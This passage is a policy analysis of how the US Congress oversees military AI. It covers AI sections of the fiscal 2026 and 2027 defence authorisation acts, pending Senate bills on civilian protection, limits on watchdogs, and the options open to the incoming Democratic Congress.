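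Congress has legislated more for the military, because it passes a defence authorisation act every year and members can attach other measures to it. Most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has come through these acts, according to Kraus (2026) in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. Trump signed the act for fiscal 2026 on 18 December 2025, after votes of 312–112 in the House and 77–20 in the Senate (Holland & Knight, 2025). The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA AI Governance Tracker Roundup 4* counts 37 sections related to AI in the act.

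The table of the main ones draws on the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) and on *The NDAA*, a July 2026 commentary by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold.

| Section | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1061 | The Pentagon tells the defence committees within 30 days when it waives Directive 3000.09, with its reasons and the expected duration |
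| 1512 | A security and governance policy for all Pentagon AI, covering risks such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data |
| 1513 | Security standards for AI contractors, weighed against the cost of slowing development; a progress report by 16 June 2026 |
| 1521 | Mandatory timelines for the officials who authorise cloud services |
| 1532 | No AI from DeepSeek, or from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, except under case-by-case waivers |
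| 1533 | A Pentagon team to write a common framework for assessing models by 1 June 2027, and assessments of major systems by 1 January 2028 |
| 1534 | A task force on "sandboxes", isolated systems where staff can experiment with AI |
| 1535 | A steering committee on advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence, with a report to Congress by 31 January 2027 |
| 6601 | National Security Agency guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage |
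| 6602 | Intelligence agencies identify AI systems that other agencies could reuse, and track how well their AI performs |
| 6603 | Testing standards for publicly available models used in classified settings |
| 6604 | Removal of DeepSeek from intelligence systems |

Apart from the bans on foreign AI, most of these sections require officials to write a policy, form a committee or report to Congress. The officials decide how strict the policy is. Section 6603 is typical in that it lists qualities to test for, such as safety, fairness and lawfulness, but sets no minimum scores.

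Section 1533 has a bigger gap because its definition of a "major" system covers only those that at least 500 people in the Pentagon use each year, and excludes systems still in research or testing. GenAI.mil easily qualifies. A model that helps 40 officers choose targets on a secret network would not, although its mistakes could do far more harm than a badly drafted email. Basumallik and colleagues want Congress to ask how the Pentagon will assess these smaller systems.

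The timetable is also slow for AI. Congress gave the Pentagon just over two years to assess its major systems, while Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of release. Staff could adopt a model, come to rely on it and move on to its successor before anyone assessed it under section 1533.

The steering committee may have too little time, since it had ten months at most to produce its report. It has no dedicated staff or budget and has to meet only once every three months. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June that it existed, though the law did not require the Pentagon to announce it. Senator Jim Banks had asked Hegseth in March for a briefing on it. Such attention could help keep the committee active, because it will continue for 11 months after its report with nothing more it has to produce.

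### The defence act for fiscal 2027

The negotiated defence bill for fiscal 2027 combines the version that the Senate Armed Services Committee reported on 16 June with the one the House passed on 22 July. The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) gives the text as of 8 December, before the final votes. Section 234 sets up a trial of automated tools for securing the data in AI systems. Section 217 concerns regional test hubs and a repository for test results. Division F is the yearly authorisation for the intelligence agencies.

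The Senate committee's draft covered military AI in more detail than the House's and drew largely on a bill by Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Liang reports that the Republican majority accepted the Democrats' language into its base text, which also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Basumallik and colleagues warned in July that the final wording could differ substantially from either draft.

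Both chambers worked on ways to report AI failures. A House Armed Services subcommittee draft included an incident and vulnerability reporting programme (section 1501) and a framework for deploying models rapidly (section 1512). The Senate committee proposed a repository that would also cover unintended behaviour and near misses. If a model labels a clinic as a barracks and an officer notices before anyone fires, the unit might correct the entry and tell nobody. With a shared record, the Pentagon could find out whether other units had seen the same mistake and whether it began with a particular update.

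Senators had introduced several stricter bills before the committee met. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares six:

- Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would require proof that AI systems used in applying force make no more errors than trained people.
- Adam Schiff's HALO Act would require tests in realistic conditions with civilians present.
- Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to a person for further review.
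- Mark Kelly's Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act would require designs that help operators understand and control a weapon.
- Coons and Reed's RAIDA Act would sort AI capabilities by how much human judgment they need.
- Kelly and the Republican Tom Cotton's WARP Act would make the Pentagon study whether AI erodes soldiers' skills.

Slotkin's test is the easiest to fail. In early trials, the Maven targeting system identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. Even a system that is more accurate than analysts on average can make errors that they would not, so the Pentagon would also have to look at which targets it got wrong. None of the bills sets a minimum time for an officer to check a recommendation.

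### Secrecy, dismissals and missing expertise

The public often learns about military AI only by chance. In June 2026, the Pentagon's chief AI officer gave a sworn declaration in a lawsuit against xAI. According to Just Security, the officer stated that Grok had contributed to work in Maven that deployed more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours during the war with Iran. The defence committees may already have heard this in classified briefings. If so, they could not have told voters, and most members of Congress could not have judged whether the committees asked good questions.

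Classification also limits the watchdogs. The Secretary of Defense can stop an audit by the Pentagon's inspector general on national security grounds, but must explain the decision to Congress. The Center for American Progress reports that the government has not published its framework for reviewing new models, and that several senators have had to write to the administration for basic information about it.

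In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including those at the Pentagon, the VA and the Small Business Administration, without the 30 days' notice the law requires. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. The offices have kept working, and the critical audits of the VA and the Small Business Administration both came out after the dismissals. But the dismissals give inspectors general a reason to be careful about investigating projects the President favours.

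Trump removed the privacy board's three Democratic members the same month, which left it with one member and no quorum. The board was one of the few bodies outside the intelligence agencies that could examine how classified surveillance affected Americans' rights.

Filling the vacancies would not supply technical expertise. An auditor can read an impact assessment without knowing much about AI, but judging the quality of the test behind it takes more skill. The agencies have the same shortage. Langevin notes that some chief AI officers combine the job with unrelated work and have little support. Congress has protected one source of expertise. Section 1507 of the fiscal 2026 act bars the Secretary of Defense from eliminating certain teams that stage mock cyberattacks for weapons tests unless he first makes specified certifications to Congress.

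### What the new Congress can do

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. When they take control in January 2027, they will chair the committees and control hearings and subpoenas. The Center for American Progress had already urged the next Congress to examine the June export controls and the delayed launch of GPT-5.6 if the current one would not. The steering committee's report on advanced AI is also due in January.

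Administration officials can resist subpoenas by claiming executive privilege, and the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute them for contempt. Committees may learn more by asking the companies. OpenAI, for example, has a copy of its Pentagon contract and attended the White House briefing on the review framework. It has less legal ground than officials do for refusing to discuss either, except where the material is classified.

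Two other powers do not depend on the President's signature. The Senate can reject his nominees for inspector general or the privacy board, though he could then use acting officials or leave the posts empty. Either chamber can also refuse to fund a programme. The joint test range in NSPM-11, for example, needs new money, but blocking it would remove a safeguard. Holding up the whole defence budget instead would disrupt far more than AI programmes. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.07 trillion. The committee also complains that the military spent all of fiscal 2025 under a stopgap funding law, its first full year under one. Such laws generally prevent new programmes from starting, whether those programmes would make AI safer or riskier.

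A new statute needs Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Those votes will be hard to get for the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, two pending bills that the Center for American Progress calls early attempts to govern frontier models. The Center's own plan for a temporary power to restrict models might also let Congress override the President's decision. Such a law could affect agencies by restricting a model their staff depend on. Trump has little reason to sign it while he can restrict models with fewer conditions.

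The yearly defence act is a better prospect. Members of both parties want it to pass, and when Trump vetoed one in December 2020, Congress overrode him within days. The Senate committee accepted the Coons–Reed language, which suggests that some rules on military AI can attract Republican votes. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreement between Congress and the Pentagon, which may make such votes easier to find.

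### Should the rules be in law?

The executive branch argues that rules should stay in memoranda because AI changes faster than Congress can legislate. OMB can correct a bad definition in a week, while one in a statute might bind agencies for years, even after everyone agreed it was wrong. For the same reason, Trump ordered a yearly review of the directive on autonomous weapons in NSPM-11, to keep up with what AI systems can do.

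The officials bound by a flexible rule can also loosen it, sometimes in secret and often just when it becomes inconvenient. So a company or ally deciding whether to trust the Pentagon's limits on surveillance has to consider what the next Secretary might do as well as the present one. Horowitz adds that parts of this administration might not feel bound by Congress's rules either.

Even an administration that supports a law can neglect it. The 2020 act gave OMB until September 2021 to issue its guidance on AI, but OMB didn't finish it until March 2024. Congress needs to include reporting requirements and deadlines in its rules, and follow up when officials miss them.

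Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress could put parts of Directive 3000.09 into law, let the Pentagon waive them, and have them expire after one or two years so that lawmakers must revisit them. This approach suits technical requirements, such as how to test a model after an update, but it suits basic rights less well. A duty to tell a claimant that AI contributed to the denial of her benefits does not depend on which model the agency used, and there is no obvious reason for it to expire.
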